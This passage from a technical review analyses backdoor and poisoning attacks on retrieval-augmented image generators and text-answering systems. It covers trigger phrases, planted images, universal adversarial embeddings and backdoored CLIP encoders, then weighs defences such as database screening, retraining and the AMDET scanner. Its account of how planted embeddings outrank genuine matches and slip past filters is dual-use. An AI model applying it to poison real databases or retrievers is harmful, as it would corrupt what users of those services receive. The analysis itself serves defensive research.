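| Best desk photographs | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Four planted bananas | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Best ordinary banana photographs | 0.16 | 0.26 |

With *k* = 4, the triggered prompt retrieves the four planted pictures of bananas, which would count as a complete success in a report. But if the attacker had planted nothing, the same prompt would have retrieved four ordinary pictures of bananas and the generator would have drawn much the same picture, so the phrase alone would have been enough. If the ordinary banana pictures had scored 0.20 instead, an unpoisoned system would have retrieved desks, and the attack would have needed the planted pictures to produce a banana.

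Separating these cases requires running the same phrases on a database with no planted pictures. The JOB supplement reports no such test. Its results include the unattacked system, but the attack success columns are blank in that row. Fang and colleagues ran the equivalent test for BadRDM and found an attack success rate of 0.5%.

The blank matters more because the baseline for retrieval may be well above zero. BadT2I and EvilEdit change only the generator, so retrieval still uses an ordinary CLIP, yet they had retrieval success rates of 10% to 28% in the text-to-image tests. With an ordinary CLIP, an arbitrary trigger should almost never retrieve planted images for an unrelated prompt. Their trigger words may have had some connection with the targets, or the measure may count loose matches. Either way, it is unclear how much of JOB's 74% to 78% depends on the attack.

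JOB reports two relevant controls. Adding the target's plain name to the prompt ("a photo of desk banana") neither retrieved the planted pictures nor produced a banana. When asked for a trigger, GPT-5 suggested an instruction to ignore the desk and generate only a banana, which also failed. JOB's optimised phrase retrieved every planted picture.

These controls are weaker than they look, because each is a single illustrated example with one target, and the supplement gives no success rate over all 15. The examples also use 16 planted pictures and retrieve 16, while the main tests use four. CLIP doesn't follow instructions, so GPT-5's sentence only adds another mention of the desk. The failure of "desk banana" is more surprising, because CLIP should connect "banana" with bananas at least as strongly as it connects "yellow treat" with them. If the result holds up across targets, the search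 is finding phrases that affect CLIP more strongly than their plain meaning suggests. The zebra phrase, which mentions only sunlight and patterns, may be another example.

The planted pictures aren't well hidden either. The attacker selects them for their closeness to "a photo of banana", so users who ask for a banana are the most likely to retrieve them. These users would get what they wanted, since the pictures in these tests show ordinary bananas. An attacker who altered the pictures could reach the same users without any trigger.

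It is also unclear who would type the phrase. An attacker who controls the prompt can write "tiger" without poisoning the database, and an innocent user is unlikely to write "near deep huge furry forest" by chance. The attack makes most sense when the attacker can slip a few words into other people's prompts, such as through a shared prompt template, and wants those words to look harmless. This situation is realistic but narrow, and JOB's tests don't include it.

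On the available evidence, "database poisoning with an optimised prompt" describes JOB better than "backdoor" does. The planted pictures may well make the output more reliable. As with BadRDM, they would probably matter most for unusual targets such as a logo, which these tests didn't include.

### How closed the black box is

JOB is presented as a black-box attack because it needs neither the victim's weights nor its gradients. However, the attacker must be able to write to the database and see what the system generates for each trial phrase. The search runs for 1,000 rounds per target, and every round needs at least one generated picture to calculate the generation reward. An attacker working on a live service would therefore have to send a thousand or more strangely worded prompts after planting the pictures. Running the search on a private copy would avoid this, but the copy would have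 to closely match the live service.

The attacker calculates the retrieval reward with their own CLIP model, so the reward predicts the victim's search only as far as the two retrievers agree. The RDM uses a public version of CLIP. An attacker with the same version can calculate exactly how the search will score any prompt against any picture they have, and must guess only what else the database contains. Most of the retriever is therefore visible to the attacker even in this black-box setting. According to the online summary, the attacker inserts CLIP embeddings into the database, which also requires the same version, because embeddings from another model would be meaningless there.

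Both victims in the main tests are RDMs, so these results don't show what happens when the retrievers differ. A descriptive phrase would probably work on a different retriever, because any model that has learned to match text with images should connect orange and black stripes with tigers, but a phrase that exploits a quirk of one encoder probably wouldn't. This is a problem for the attack because the phrases most likely to work on an unknown retriever are also the most likely to work without any planted pictures.

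Studies of systems that answer in text give mixed evidence about whether attacks transfer between models. Shereen (2026), in *One Pic Is All It Takes*, attacked systems that retrieve images of document pages. A single poisoned image could succeed against chosen questions or questions in general, but black-box attacks on questions in general failed. Wang and colleagues found that documents they had optimised with full access to one set of models also worked on other models. JOB changes the prompt as well as the database, so it should transfer more easily than either of these attacks, but this is an inference.

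### The tests on Stability.ai and DALL·E 3

JOB's developers also tried their attack on two commercial image services, Stability.ai and OpenAI's DALL·E 3. They didn't poison either company's data. The online summary of *Red-teaming Retrieval-Augmented Diffusion Models via Poisoning Knowledge Bases* states that they simulated the poisoned databases, and gives these results:

| Service | Retrieval success | Generation success | CLIP similarity to target |
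|---|---|---|---|
| Stability.ai | 72.2% | 49.6% | 0.283 |
| DALL·E 3 | 58.8% | 40.3% | 0.280 |

The attack needed an extra step to turn embeddings into captions. Apparently the researchers ran the search themselves, described the retrieved pictures in words, and sent the description to the service with the user's prompt. For example, a prompt for a killer whale "under harsh sunlight revealing patterns" produced zebras on Stability.ai, and a prompt for a jeep with the forest phrase produced black bears on DALL·E 3.

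If the set-up was as it appears, the services never searched a poisoned database. They received a text that mentioned a jeep and a bear, and often drew the bear. Any text-to-image generator might do the same if a user typed both descriptions. The retrieval success rates also differ by 13 points between the two services. They should have been identical if the phrases and database were the same, because the search happens before the service receives anything. Perhaps the researchers looked for different phrases for each service.

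The results are better evidence about a company that might build its own retrieval system and pass captions of the retrieved pictures to a commercial generator than about the wider threat outside the laboratory, which the summary presents them as proving. A poisoned picture could influence such a system if its caption still names the target, even though the generator never receives the picture. The lower rate for DALL·E 3 may mean that some of the attacker's influence is lost when pictures are converted to captions.

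## Poisoned images that need no trigger

BadRDM and JOB both need a particular phrase in the prompt. In trigger-free poisoning, the attacker plants an image that the search returns for ordinary prompts, either on one subject or on almost any subject. The attack can therefore reach users whose prompts the attacker cannot influence. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang et al., 2026), a survey of attacks on text-answering systems, makes the same distinction between backdoors and plain "corpus poisoning".

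Most of the measurements below come from systems that retrieve images but answer in text. Applying them to image generators is an inference, and some parts of it are more certain than others.

### The two conditions

The usual analysis of these attacks comes from text systems. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, considered an attacker who picks a question, such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", and a false answer, such as "Tim Cook". The attacker then adds texts to the database so that a chatbot gives the false answer. For a planted text $p$, a question $q$ and a false answer $r$, they derived two conditions:

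$$p\in\xi_k(q,\mathcal D\cup\Gamma)\qquad\text{and}\qquad G(q,\{p\})=r$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the set of planted texts and $G$ is the model that writes the answer. The retrieval condition requires $p$ to be among the *k* results for the question. The generation condition requires the model to give the false answer when $p$ is the only text it receives. Zou and colleagues reason that such a text is also likely to work alongside others.

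The conditions can conflict, because a planted text that only repeats the question would rank very high in the search but contain no false answer. Zou and colleagues therefore join a text that resembles the question to one that leads the chatbot to the false answer. When they planted five such texts per question among 2.7 million clean ones, the chatbot gave the false answer to 97% of the questions in one dataset. The attacker had no access to the retriever or the chatbot.

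An attack that retrieves one item succeeds only when it meets both conditions, so its success rate is a product:

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{target output}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

### Images aimed at one question

*MM-PoisonRAG* (Ha, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to a system that searches for captioned pictures. The system compares the user's question with each image in CLIP's embedding space, and a vision-language model answers from the best matches. In one example, the user asks what colour dress Jennie wore at the 2023 Met Gala. The true answer is black, so the attacker writes a caption about a white dress and generates a matching picture with Stable Diffusion.

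An attacker with no access to the system could use poisoned images to get their chosen answer up to 46.4% of the time on MultimodalQA, a set of 125 questions. An attacker with the retriever's weights could also adjust each image's pixels to move its embedding towards the question, which raised the best result to 56.8%.

On a second dataset, WebQA, the adjusted pictures reached the answering model for 99.8% of questions, but the model gave the attacker's answer to only 23.0%. The model receives two pictures per question here. Ha and colleagues suggest that a genuine one helps it recover, but this can't be the main reason, because the search found only 10.9% of the genuine pictures after the attack.

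A simpler explanation is that the model was already bad at these questions, answering 26.0% of them correctly before the attack. On MultimodalQA, it answered 59.2% correctly before the attack and gave the attacker's answer to 56.8% afterwards. On both sets, the model followed planted evidence almost as often as it had followed genuine evidence. Ha and colleagues had kept only questions that two models got wrong without retrieval, so the models had learned little in training that could counter the planted pictures.

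The attack also put its false claim in the caption, which the answering model could read. An RDM receives no captions, so a more relevant test is *Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which puts the false claim only in the picture. The attacker starts with a real picture that answers the question and edits only the detail that determines the answer, such as the toes if the question is "How many toes does a rooster have?" One model plans the edit, an image editor makes it, and the first model checks whether the result supports the false answer.

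Liang and colleagues added each edited picture to a database of 30,000 ordinary photographs from COCO or Flickr30k, and the system retrieved one picture per question. They tested six answering models and two search methods, one comparing the question with automatically written captions and the other comparing it directly with the images. End-to-end success ranged from 40.2% to 65.4%.

The product formula fits these results well. The edited picture ranked first for 57% to 88% of questions, depending on the search method and database. When the models received it, they gave the false answer to 70% of questions on average. Multiplying the two rates gives 40% to 61%.

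Liang and colleagues also checked which questions each model could answer correctly without retrieval. The edited picture still changed 62.4% of those correct answers to the attacker's.

Two choices in the study favour the attacker. The rates leave out the 27% of edits that failed the check, although an attacker could retry those. The databases also held general photographs, so few of them competed with a picture of a rare bird. Even so, with CLIP and COCO photographs, the share of questions for which the edited picture ranked first fell from 88.7% among 1,000 photographs to 74.6% among 10,000 and 66.8% among 30,000. The original RDM searches 20 million, but it retrieves four pictures instead of one, so the edited picture need not rank first.

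### One image for almost every prompt

A planted image can also target all prompts at once, because CLIP places text embeddings in one region of the shared space and image embeddings in another. This separation means that even a well-matched picture has a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with its prompt. If an attacker moves an image's embedding towards the text region, that image can outscore pictures that really match.

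Let $\bar c$ be the average cosine between two different prompts, and let $a$ be the planted image's cosine with the average of many prompt embeddings. If the rest of the image's embedding has nothing to do with a new prompt, the image's cosine with that prompt is about

$$a\sqrt{\bar c}$$

If $\bar c$ is 0.5, a value made up for illustration, an image with $a=0.5$ scores about 0.35 for a typical prompt, which is higher than most genuine matches.

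In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) averaged the embeddings of 100 captions, then changed an ordinary image's pixels, each by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels, to bring its embedding as close to that average as possible. In a gallery of 5,000 pictures, one such image ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 captions, while the most frequently retrieved natural picture ranked first for only 102. An attacker can also average captions on one subject, such as cars, to target only prompts about it. The tests covered only retrieval, with no image generator.

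Shereen tested both conditions on a system that retrieves images of document pages. The attacker had full access to the retriever and the answering model, and optimised a single page image on 80 questions so that the model would reply "I will not reply to you!" Shereen then tested the image on the other 20 questions, with a database of 1,000 pages.

| Retriever | Poisoned page ranked first | Poisoned page in the top five |
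|---|---|---|
| CLIP (large version) | 90–98% | 99–100% |
| GME | 0% | 13–19% |
| ColPali | 0% | 5–6% |

The ranges cover three answering models. When the poisoned page was the only one supplied, nearly every combination of models gave the attacker's reply almost every time, so the obstacle was getting the page retrieved. Shereen attributes the difference between retrievers to the gap between text and image embeddings, which is wide in CLIP and very small in two newer retrievers, GME and ColPali.

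This leaves the RDM vulnerable, because its retriever is CLIP, whose weights are public. An attacker who didn't know the retriever would do much worse, since Shereen's black-box universal attacks failed.

Ha and colleagues made a universal image from random noise. With access to every model in the system, they reduced the share of correct answers to 0.0% in the most successful configuration, but only from 51.2% to 23.2% in the least successful. They optimised the image on the whole question set, so these figures may not hold for new questions.

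Attackers can also cover a narrow field with a few dozen images. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attacked systems that take a medical image from the user and retrieve similar images with their reports. Their attack, M3Att, needs a sample of the database but no knowledge of users' queries. It sorts the sample into 40 clusters and adjusts one image towards the centre of each, so that most new scans will resemble at least one planted image. GPT-5 then rewrites the attached reports, for instance changing "massive" to "moderate".

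M3Att reduced performance by 8.78% on average across the medical tasks. Most of the harm disappeared when Yang and colleagues kept the adjusted images but restored the true reports. The adjusted images mainly served to get the false reports retrieved. False reports can't affect an RDM, which doesn't receive the retrieved text, but they might affect Re-Imagen, whose generator receives the captions of retrieved pictures as well as the pictures themselves.

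### What changes when the output is a picture

The retrieval condition carries over well to an RDM, because several of these systems also search with CLIP. The main difference is scale, as the tests whose database size is clear used at most 30,000 pictures. A larger database should weaken a universal image less than an ordinary one, because a universal image outscores genuine matches by a margin rather than scoring about as high as they do. None of these studies measured this with 20 million pictures.

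The generation condition is less certain to hold in an RDM. A text-answering system searches by embedding but gives the model the image itself. The edit to the rooster's toes works there because it barely changes the embedding but is still clear in the image. An RDM gives its generator only the embedding, so such an edit gives the generator almost no new information.

This suggests that the two conditions pull against each other in an RDM, because one list of numbers has to win the search and carry the attacker's content. The geometry suggests that the conflict is weak. Suppose a prompt names a lighthouse, the best genuine pictures have a cosine of 0.34 with it, and a photograph of a gun has 0.14. The attacker needs to raise the gun's score to 0.35. If the embedding moves straight towards the prompt, its cosine with the original gun embedding is still

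$$0.35\times0.14+\sqrt{1-0.35^2}\,\sqrt{1-0.14^2}\approx0.98$$

An image's embedding can therefore score higher than every genuine lighthouse image and still represent a gun almost completely. Matching scores in CLIP are so low that the search constrains only a small part of the embedding. The embedding of a universal image with $a=0.5$ would have to move further, but by the same reasoning would keep a cosine of about 0.95 with the original. An attacker who pushed it as close as possible to the average caption, as Zhang and colleagues did, would probably lose more of the image's original content.

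The calculation shows only that such embeddings exist, not how to find pixels that produce them. Ha and colleagues did, however, make planted images that were 31% to 41% more similar to the questions than the genuine pictures were. A supplier who publishes only embeddings could skip the search for pixels.

An RDM also uses the retrieved embeddings whether or not they are plausible, whereas a language model can compare a retrieved claim with what it learned in training and reject it. Yang and colleagues made their false reports subtle because medical models tend to correct obvious errors or refuse to answer. But the language models' ability to reject evidence was modest protection at best, given how often Vis-Poison changed answers that the models had known.

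A generator could be harder to steer when a planted image conflicts with the prompt. An RDM also mixes four retrieved embeddings, so a single planted one might change the result only slightly. In the Vis-Poison tests, supplying three pictures instead of one lowered the models' rate of false answers from 70.6% to 63.1%. Blending four embeddings could weaken the effect more, because the generator has to produce one image and can't select one source over the others. An attacker can respond by planting four pictures.

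### A hypothetical landmark

In a hypothetical case, the database contains three photographs of a white lighthouse on a remote island. An attacker recolours the tower red in some real photographs of the lighthouse and gets four of them into the database. A user then asks for a picture of the lighthouse by name.

The search fills four places from seven good candidates. If all seven score about the same, the planted pictures take 2.3 places on average, and more if the attacker selects versions with high CLIP scores. For a landmark with 1,000 equally good photographs, the average would be 0.02, so the attacker would have to adjust the planted pictures' pixels to outrank the photographs.

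The prompt doesn't mention the tower's colour, so the planted pictures don't conflict with it. This makes the attack easier than turning a desk into a banana. The generator also has little information about a rare building, and the user may not know what it looks like.

How much of the change appears in the output would depend on the system. An RDM might well reproduce a red tower, because colour is prominent enough to affect a CLIP embedding, but it would probably lose a false date carved above the door. Re-Imagen, or a web-searching agent that passes whole pictures to its generator, could copy more detail. In a rough parallel, colour changes in Vis-Poison misled the answering models 86.9% of the time, compared with 58.0% for changes in the number of objects.

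The attacker must still get the photographs into the collection. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that someone could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. That estimate is for text and does not cover whether a developer would later collect a planted picture.

### Adversarial references and skewed databases

*Mind the Trojan Horse* (2025) bears directly on the generation condition. It describes attacks through IP-Adapter, an add-on that lets a text-to-image generator take a picture as part of its prompt. The attacker makes a barely visible change to a harmless-looking picture, which is meant to make the generator produce sexual or otherwise unsuitable content. In these attacks the attacker supplies the picture directly, whereas an attack on a retrieval system would also need the search to return it.

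The closest evidence for RDMs themselves is the WikiArt experiment, in which a new database changed the output without any trigger. But Blattmann and colleagues replaced every entry, so the experiment doesn't show how few planted pictures would be enough. The tests of BadRDM and JOB don't show this either, because both used triggers.

A skewed database could also change how a generator depicts groups of people. The prompt "a photo of a doctor" doesn't specify sex, age or ethnicity, so the retrieved pictures may determine them. If the database and retriever are fixed, the same prompt always returns the same four pictures. An attacker could affect every user of that prompt with four high-ranking pictures, even if the thousand other pictures of doctors in the database were a fair sample. This too is an inference from the design.

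Tran and colleagues describe BRRA, an attack that adds plausible but biased documents to a text system's database, then adds more documents based on the biased answers that result. An image collection that takes in generated pictures could develop the same feedback loop, even without an attacker to maintain it.

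## Checking the database and the retriever before use

A user who downloads a retrieval database and a retriever can examine both before running any prompts. Checking only one is not enough, because BadRDM depends mainly on the altered text encoder, while JOB and the trigger-free attacks depend on pictures in the database and work with an ordinary CLIP.

### Screening the pictures

A vision-language model could check every picture in the database and remove the harmful ones. Fang and colleagues suggest a recent model such as Qwen3-VL. They expect this to be accurate and to help against retrieval attacks in general, but they didn't test it. If the model took a tenth of a second per picture, checking 20 million pictures would take 23 days on one graphics card. The work can be split across many cards and needs to be done only once, so a company could afford it more easily than a hobbyist.

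False alarms are a bigger difficulty, because planted pictures are so rare. Suppose the filter catches all four of BadRDM's planted pictures and wrongly flags just 0.1% of the others. In a database of 20 million, the number of clean pictures it flags is

$$0.001\times 20{,}000{,}000=20{,}000$$

A flagged picture would then have a 1 in 5,001 chance of being planted. For half of the flagged pictures to be planted, the filter could wrongly flag only one in every five million clean pictures. An untouched database would produce about 20,000 flags, so the user can't tell from the number of flags whether anyone has tampered with it.

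This matters less if the user only wants to clean the database. Deleting everything the filter flags removes 0.1% of the pictures, which would hardly affect an image generator. A person could also review all the flagged pictures in about 28 hours, at five seconds each. But neither approach works unless the filter flags the planted pictures.

Inspecting a picture on its own often wouldn't expose an attack, because nearly all the targets in the BadRDM and JOB tests are harmless things such as tigers and bananas. A picture of a tiger is a problem only for someone who asked for something else, and the picture doesn't show what they asked for. A company's logo or a recoloured lighthouse would also pass inspection.

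Screening is more promising when the target is a gun or something pornographic. Deleting the whole category may then be worthwhile, because a poisoned retriever could still find ordinary photographs of guns if only the planted pictures were removed. An RDM that also receives the prompt's embedding might still draw a gun, because the poisoned text encoder would give the prompt an embedding that already resembles a gun's. No published test covers this case.

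A filter could also check for AI-generated pictures. Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced the planted pictures for both JOB and BadRDM's text-to-image task, so this check might find them in a collection of photographs. An attacker could easily avoid it by planting real photographs.

When the supplier claims to have used a public collection, comparing the database with the source pictures, as described earlier, avoids most of the false alarms because the check doesn't depend on what a picture shows. For example, a picture that isn't from OpenImages doesn't belong in a database of OpenImages crops.

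### Looking for outliers among the embeddings

If the supplier publishes only embeddings, the user can't check the pictures with a vision-language model, but can still search for embeddings in unusual positions. Fang and colleagues did this by ranking entries by the distance to their $j$-th nearest neighbour, from largest to smallest. Planted pictures would appear near the top if they lay far from ordinary ones.

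| $j$ | Highest rank of a planted picture | Lowest rank of a planted picture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 million | 11.2 million |
| 2 | 1.3 million | 13.3 million |
| 4 | 11,940 | 11.2 million |
| 8 | 11,940 | 13.3 million |
| 16 | 11,940 | 13.3 million |
| 32 | 11,940 | 13.3 million |

Fang and colleagues call the test a failure because no planted picture was among the top anomalies for any $j$. They attribute this to the database's size and number of dimensions, which leave the planted embeddings mixed in with clean ones. But from $j=4$ upwards, one of the four planted pictures ranks about 12,000th out of 20 million entries, so a user could remove it by deleting only the most anomalous 0.06% of the database.

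A plausible cause of the change at $j=4$ is that Stable Diffusion made all four pictures from the same sentence, so the three nearest neighbours of each may well be the other three. The fourth nearest must then be a picture the attacker didn't plant, and it could be much further away. An attacker who knew about the test could plant a few more similar pictures to keep the distance short. A test for small, tight groups wouldn't solve the problem either, because overlapping crops of one photograph probably form such groups too.

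However, the ranks are doubtful. The full table has 24 ranks but only seven different values, which recur for different pictures and different values of $j$. For example, 11,940 is the rank of the third picture at $j=4$ and $j=32$, the second at $j=8$, and the fourth at $j=16$. Real ranks among millions of entries would hardly ever repeat like this, so the table probably contains errors. Its caption also gives the database size as 200 million, while the main text gives 20 million. No rank is above 13.3 million, which fits the smaller number better. The test can't count as evidence for or against outlier detection until someone repeats it.

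Finding one planted picture would do little against BadRDM, since the attack worked as well with three as with four. Removing all four by this ranking would require deleting more than half of the database.

Universal images, which attackers design to match almost every prompt, should be easier to find. A user could run thousands of ordinary captions through the search and count how often each entry comes first. In the hubness tests described earlier, a planted image came first more than 200 times as often as any natural picture. This check works even if the database holds only embeddings, without the images. It would miss an image aimed at one subject unless enough of the captions were about that subject.

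### Retraining a suspect retriever

If the supplied retriever may contain a backdoor, the user can try to remove the backdoor by training the retriever further. Fang and colleagues tested three ways of doing this on the text-to-image task.

The simplest defence is clean fine-tuning, in which the user continues CLIP's ordinary contrastive training on captioned pictures that contain no triggers. The resulting weight changes are meant to remove the encoder's response to the trigger. But because the trigger "cf." never appears in the clean captions, the training never directly corrects how the encoder processes it. BadRDM's benign loss is also the same contrastive loss, so the attacker has already found weights that do well on clean captions and keep the backdoor.

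CleanCLIP adds a second kind of training, which fine-tunes the image and text encoders separately on clean data to break the association between trigger and target, according to *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The text encoder learns to match a caption with a slightly altered copy of that caption, which should lead it to use the whole sentence instead of a single odd string.

Backdoor unlearning tries to remove particular associations without changing the rest of the model. Fang and colleagues adapted local token unlearning, which identifies suspicious examples and then trains the model to forget what it learned from them. This suits someone who has the poisoned training data, which a user who downloads a finished retriever does not have.

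| Retriever | ASR | Triggered pictures' similarity to target | Clean FID | Clean CLIP-FID | Clean CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no repair | 96.4% | 0.305 | 21.6 | 3.7 | 0.304 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 81.0% | 0.283 | 18.7 | 5.7 | 0.297 |
| CleanCLIP | 90.3% | 0.297 | 19.2 | 5.9 | 0.297 |
| Backdoor unlearning | 90.2% | 0.279 | 22.6 | 4.4 | 0.289 |
| Never poisoned | 0.5% | 0.142 | 22.1 | 5.5 | 0.297 |

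None of the repairs comes close to removing the backdoor. The triggered pictures also remain about twice as similar to the target as pictures from a system that was never poisoned.

The main problem with these repairs is that they don't work. The loss of quality is smaller than it looks, because the attacker's training had made the retriever better than the original CLIP. Fang and colleagues say that fine-tuning harms clean performance, and CLIP-FID and CLIP similarity did get worse, although FID improved for two of the three repairs. But after clean fine-tuning, CLIP-FID and CLIP similarity were almost exactly where they would have been without any attack. Only unlearning left CLIP similarity clearly below that level.

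CleanCLIP is the more elaborate method, yet oddly it removed less of the backdoor than plain fine-tuning. The results cover only one version of each repair, and the number of training passes and the learning rate strongly affect how much a model forgets. Longer or more aggressive training might remove more of the backdoor but also do more damage. No test combined a repaired retriever with a cleaned database.

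Yao and colleagues provide separate evidence about CleanCLIP, including tests of retrieval. Their attacker has no access to the retriever and can only add captioned pictures to the web data that someone else will use to train CLIP. The attacker writes captions for the target class with background details that fit it, so that the poisoned text looks natural and gives a consistent signal. In the backdoor version, adding a trigger word or sentence to a query makes the model return pictures of the target class. In the attack's best result, the first picture returned was from that class for 98.68% of triggered queries.

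They report that this attack got past CleanCLIP and two defences that work during the original training, RoCLIP and SafeCLIP. RoCLIP pairs each picture with the most similar text in a pool instead of its own caption, which separates a poisoned picture from its poisoned caption. SafeCLIP sorts the training pairs into safe and suspicious ones. Only the developer who trains CLIP can use RoCLIP or SafeCLIP. A person who downloads a retriever could still use CleanCLIP, but it has failed against text triggers in two studies.

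*InverTune* (2025) aims to make repair more precise. It identifies the attacker's target, reconstructs a trigger that leads to it, and then fine-tunes the model, guided by the internal activations involved. Training against a reconstructed trigger should work better than relying on the encoder to forget an unknown one. However, the first step looks for a target label, which suits a backdoor whose target is a single label such as "banana" better than one whose target is a whole sentence. It is therefore unclear how well InverTune would work on BadRDM.

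Suppressing the trigger may not restore the encoder either. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (2026) examines text encoders poisoned to produce a certain style and finds damage even when the trigger is absent. In one example, after the attacker linked the trigger "6" to black-and-white pictures, the ordinary prompt "a black and white photo of a cat" gave a colour picture. Repairs that focus on the trigger can lower the ASR without removing this distortion around the target. BadRDM's averages for clean prompts show no such damage, but they come from general captions. Prompts about the target itself, such as tigers or forests, would be a better test.

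### Scanning a retriever for a backdoor

A user might prefer to check a retriever for a backdoor before deciding what to do with it. Fang and colleagues tried two standard anomaly detectors on the embeddings of clean and triggered prompts. Activation clustering sorts the embeddings into groups and checks for a suspicious group. An isolation forest splits the data at random and measures how many splits it takes to isolate each point.

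At a false alarm rate of 5%, clustering caught 16.4% of the triggered prompts and the isolation forest caught 21.3%. Fang and colleagues attribute these low rates to their short triggers. The detectors also need triggered prompts to examine, and a user who doesn't know the trigger can't supply any before the system goes into use.

Testing every possible trigger is infeasible. CLIP's text encoder has a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Testing each token on its own would be easy, but there are about 2.4 billion pairs and 6 billion billion sequences of four.

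*Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AMDET, a scanner that looks for triggers without trying to guess their words. Inside the text encoder, every token in a prompt has its own vector. In an ordinary prompt, the encoder's attention goes mostly to a marker at the start of the text. In a triggered prompt, it goes mostly to the trigger, and all the tokens' vectors become very alike, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8. AMDET searches for anything that can cause this effect.

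It inserts an artificial vector $v$ just after the start of each prompt and adjusts it to minimise

$$-\sum_{i,j}\cos(h_i,h_j)+\lambda\cos\big(f(p),f(p\oplus v)\big)+\gamma\cos\big(f(p\oplus v),f_0(p\oplus v)\big)$$

summed over several thousand ordinary prompts. Here $p$ is a prompt, $p\oplus v$ the same prompt with the vector inserted, and $h_i$ the resulting vector of token $i$. The suspect encoder is $f$, and $f_0$ is a trusted one, usually OpenAI's CLIP. The first term makes the tokens alike. The second moves the prompt away from its original meaning, and the third makes the suspect encoder disagree with the trusted one. The constants $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set the balance. If one vector can do all this for nearly every prompt, the encoder probably has a backdoor.

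Wang and colleagues found that even the original CLIP has vectors that take over its prompts in a similar way, though nobody planted them. They distinguish these natural weak points from planted backdoors by changing the vector slightly and measuring the loss. The loss forms a smooth bowl around a planted backdoor but is irregular around a natural weak point.

Wang and colleagues tested AMDET on 1,800 backdoored encoders and 1,800 clean ones. In the group relevant to BadRDM, text triggers lead to the embedding of a target image. Among the CLIP encoders in that group, AMDET caught 90.7% of the backdoors, and 87.7% of its alarms were correct. A scan took five to six minutes on one consumer graphics card. With SigLIP, which BadRDM has also attacked successfully, AMDET raised no false alarms but caught only 78.7% of the backdoors.

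These figures come from a test set in which half of the encoders had backdoors. They imply false alarms for 12.7% of the clean CLIP encoders. If only one in a hundred downloaded retrievers had a backdoor, about 7% of alarms would be correct. A false alarm matters less here than in database screening, because the user can replace the one retriever it affects. Precision was only 75.7% in another set of CLIP tests, apparently with the same thresholds, so the number of false alarms is uncertain.

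AMDET also held up when the attacker knew about it. Wang and colleagues trained backdoors with an extra penalty for making the tokens alike, and AMDET still caught about 97% of them. This is a point in its favour, because Kuniyilh and Machacy conclude in their survey that defences for contrastive encoders often fail against attackers who adapt. AMDET caught fewer, about 80%, when one encoder had several triggers. The BadRDM attack plants two triggers by default and also worked with 16.

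AMDET has been tested on encoders, not retrieval systems, and nobody has reported running it on BadRDM. BadRDM's loss also differs from the one used in those tests, because it pushes triggered prompts away from ordinary pictures as well as pulling them towards the target. The main effect should be similar, since both attacks make one short string override the rest of the prompt, but this is an inference.

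If the method does work, the vector it finds could also help a user investigate the attack. For CLIP with image targets, the embedding this vector produced had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the one the real trigger produced. A user could search the suspect database with that embedding and look at the first few results. This would probably bring up the planted pictures, or at least show what the attacker wanted, without screening all 20 million entries. With SigLIP the cosine similarity was only 0.49, so the search would be much less reliable.

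Most other recent work on CLIP backdoors deals with images. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) lists retrieval systems among the settings where people use CLIP without access to its weights, but it defends the image encoder against visual triggers. BadRDM uses text triggers and leaves the image encoder unchanged, so this defence would protect the wrong encoder.

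AMDET needs a trusted encoder for comparison, and without one it caught none of the backdoors. This limits its value, because anyone who can run it already has a clean retriever and could use that instead.

### Replacing the retriever with a trusted copy

Replacing the text encoder with the original should work well against BadRDM, because the original still matches the stored image embeddings. It also suits an RDM that was trained on the original CLIP's embeddings.

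Fang and colleagues didn't measure this, but it is fairly safe to infer that the ASR would fall to about 0.5%, the rate for an unpoisoned system, even with the planted pictures still in the database. The best repair they tested left the rate at 81.0%.

A careful user would do the following:

1. Download CLIP from OpenAI and compare its image encoder with the supplier's. After BadRDM the two should be identical.
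2. Encode a sample of the database pictures with the original and compare the results with the stored embeddings.
3. Use the original text encoder for the search and for any prompt embedding that goes to the generator.
4. Run some ordinary prompts and check that the best matches have a cosine of around 0.3.

These steps are still needed if the supplier digitally signs its files, because the signature would confirm only that the files came from the supplier, who is the attacker in BadRDM's scenario.

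The user would lose the gains from the supplier's training, which in BadRDM's case were a small improvement in FID and a larger one in CLIP-FID. The user could probably recover most of these gains by training the original CLIP with only the benign loss, which would take less computation than the attack did.

Replacement is harder if the supplier has also changed the image encoder, because the stored embeddings would then belong to a different space and the original text encoder would match them badly. The user can encode the pictures again only if the database includes them and not just their embeddings. At 1,000 pictures a second, encoding 20 million would take less than six hours.

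A supplier could do this on purpose. Applying the same rotation to every image and text embedding leaves the cosine similarities between them unchanged, so the supplier's retriever would work as before, while searches with the original text encoder would return nonsense. An RDM offers some protection, because its generator expects embeddings in the original space and would produce poor pictures. A system that passes whole retrieved pictures to the generator would show no sign of the change. This attack is an inference from the geometry, and no source tests it.

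AMDET and the replacement strategy both depend on the trusted copy being clean, which is not guaranteed. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, and Yao and colleagues showed that poisoned captions in such data can plant a text backdoor. There is no evidence that anyone did this to OpenAI's model. The original is a much safer choice because an attacker would have needed to place the captions before 2021, whereas a malicious supplier can alter a retriever at any time.

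Replacing the retriever does not protect against JOB, the attack from *Red-teaming Retrieval-Augmented Diffusion Models via Poisoning Knowledge Bases*, because JOB does not need an altered retriever. A user who replaces a customised retriever with OpenAI's gets rid of BadRDM, but may be installing the encoder that a JOB attacker tuned the phrase for.

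## Checking prompts, retrieved images and outputs during use

An operator can also check each request as it passes through the system. This matters most when the operator can't replace the retriever, or when the attack, like JOB, works with a clean retriever. Unlike inspecting the retriever beforehand, checking during use doesn't require guessing the trigger, because the prompt contains it.

### Altering the prompt

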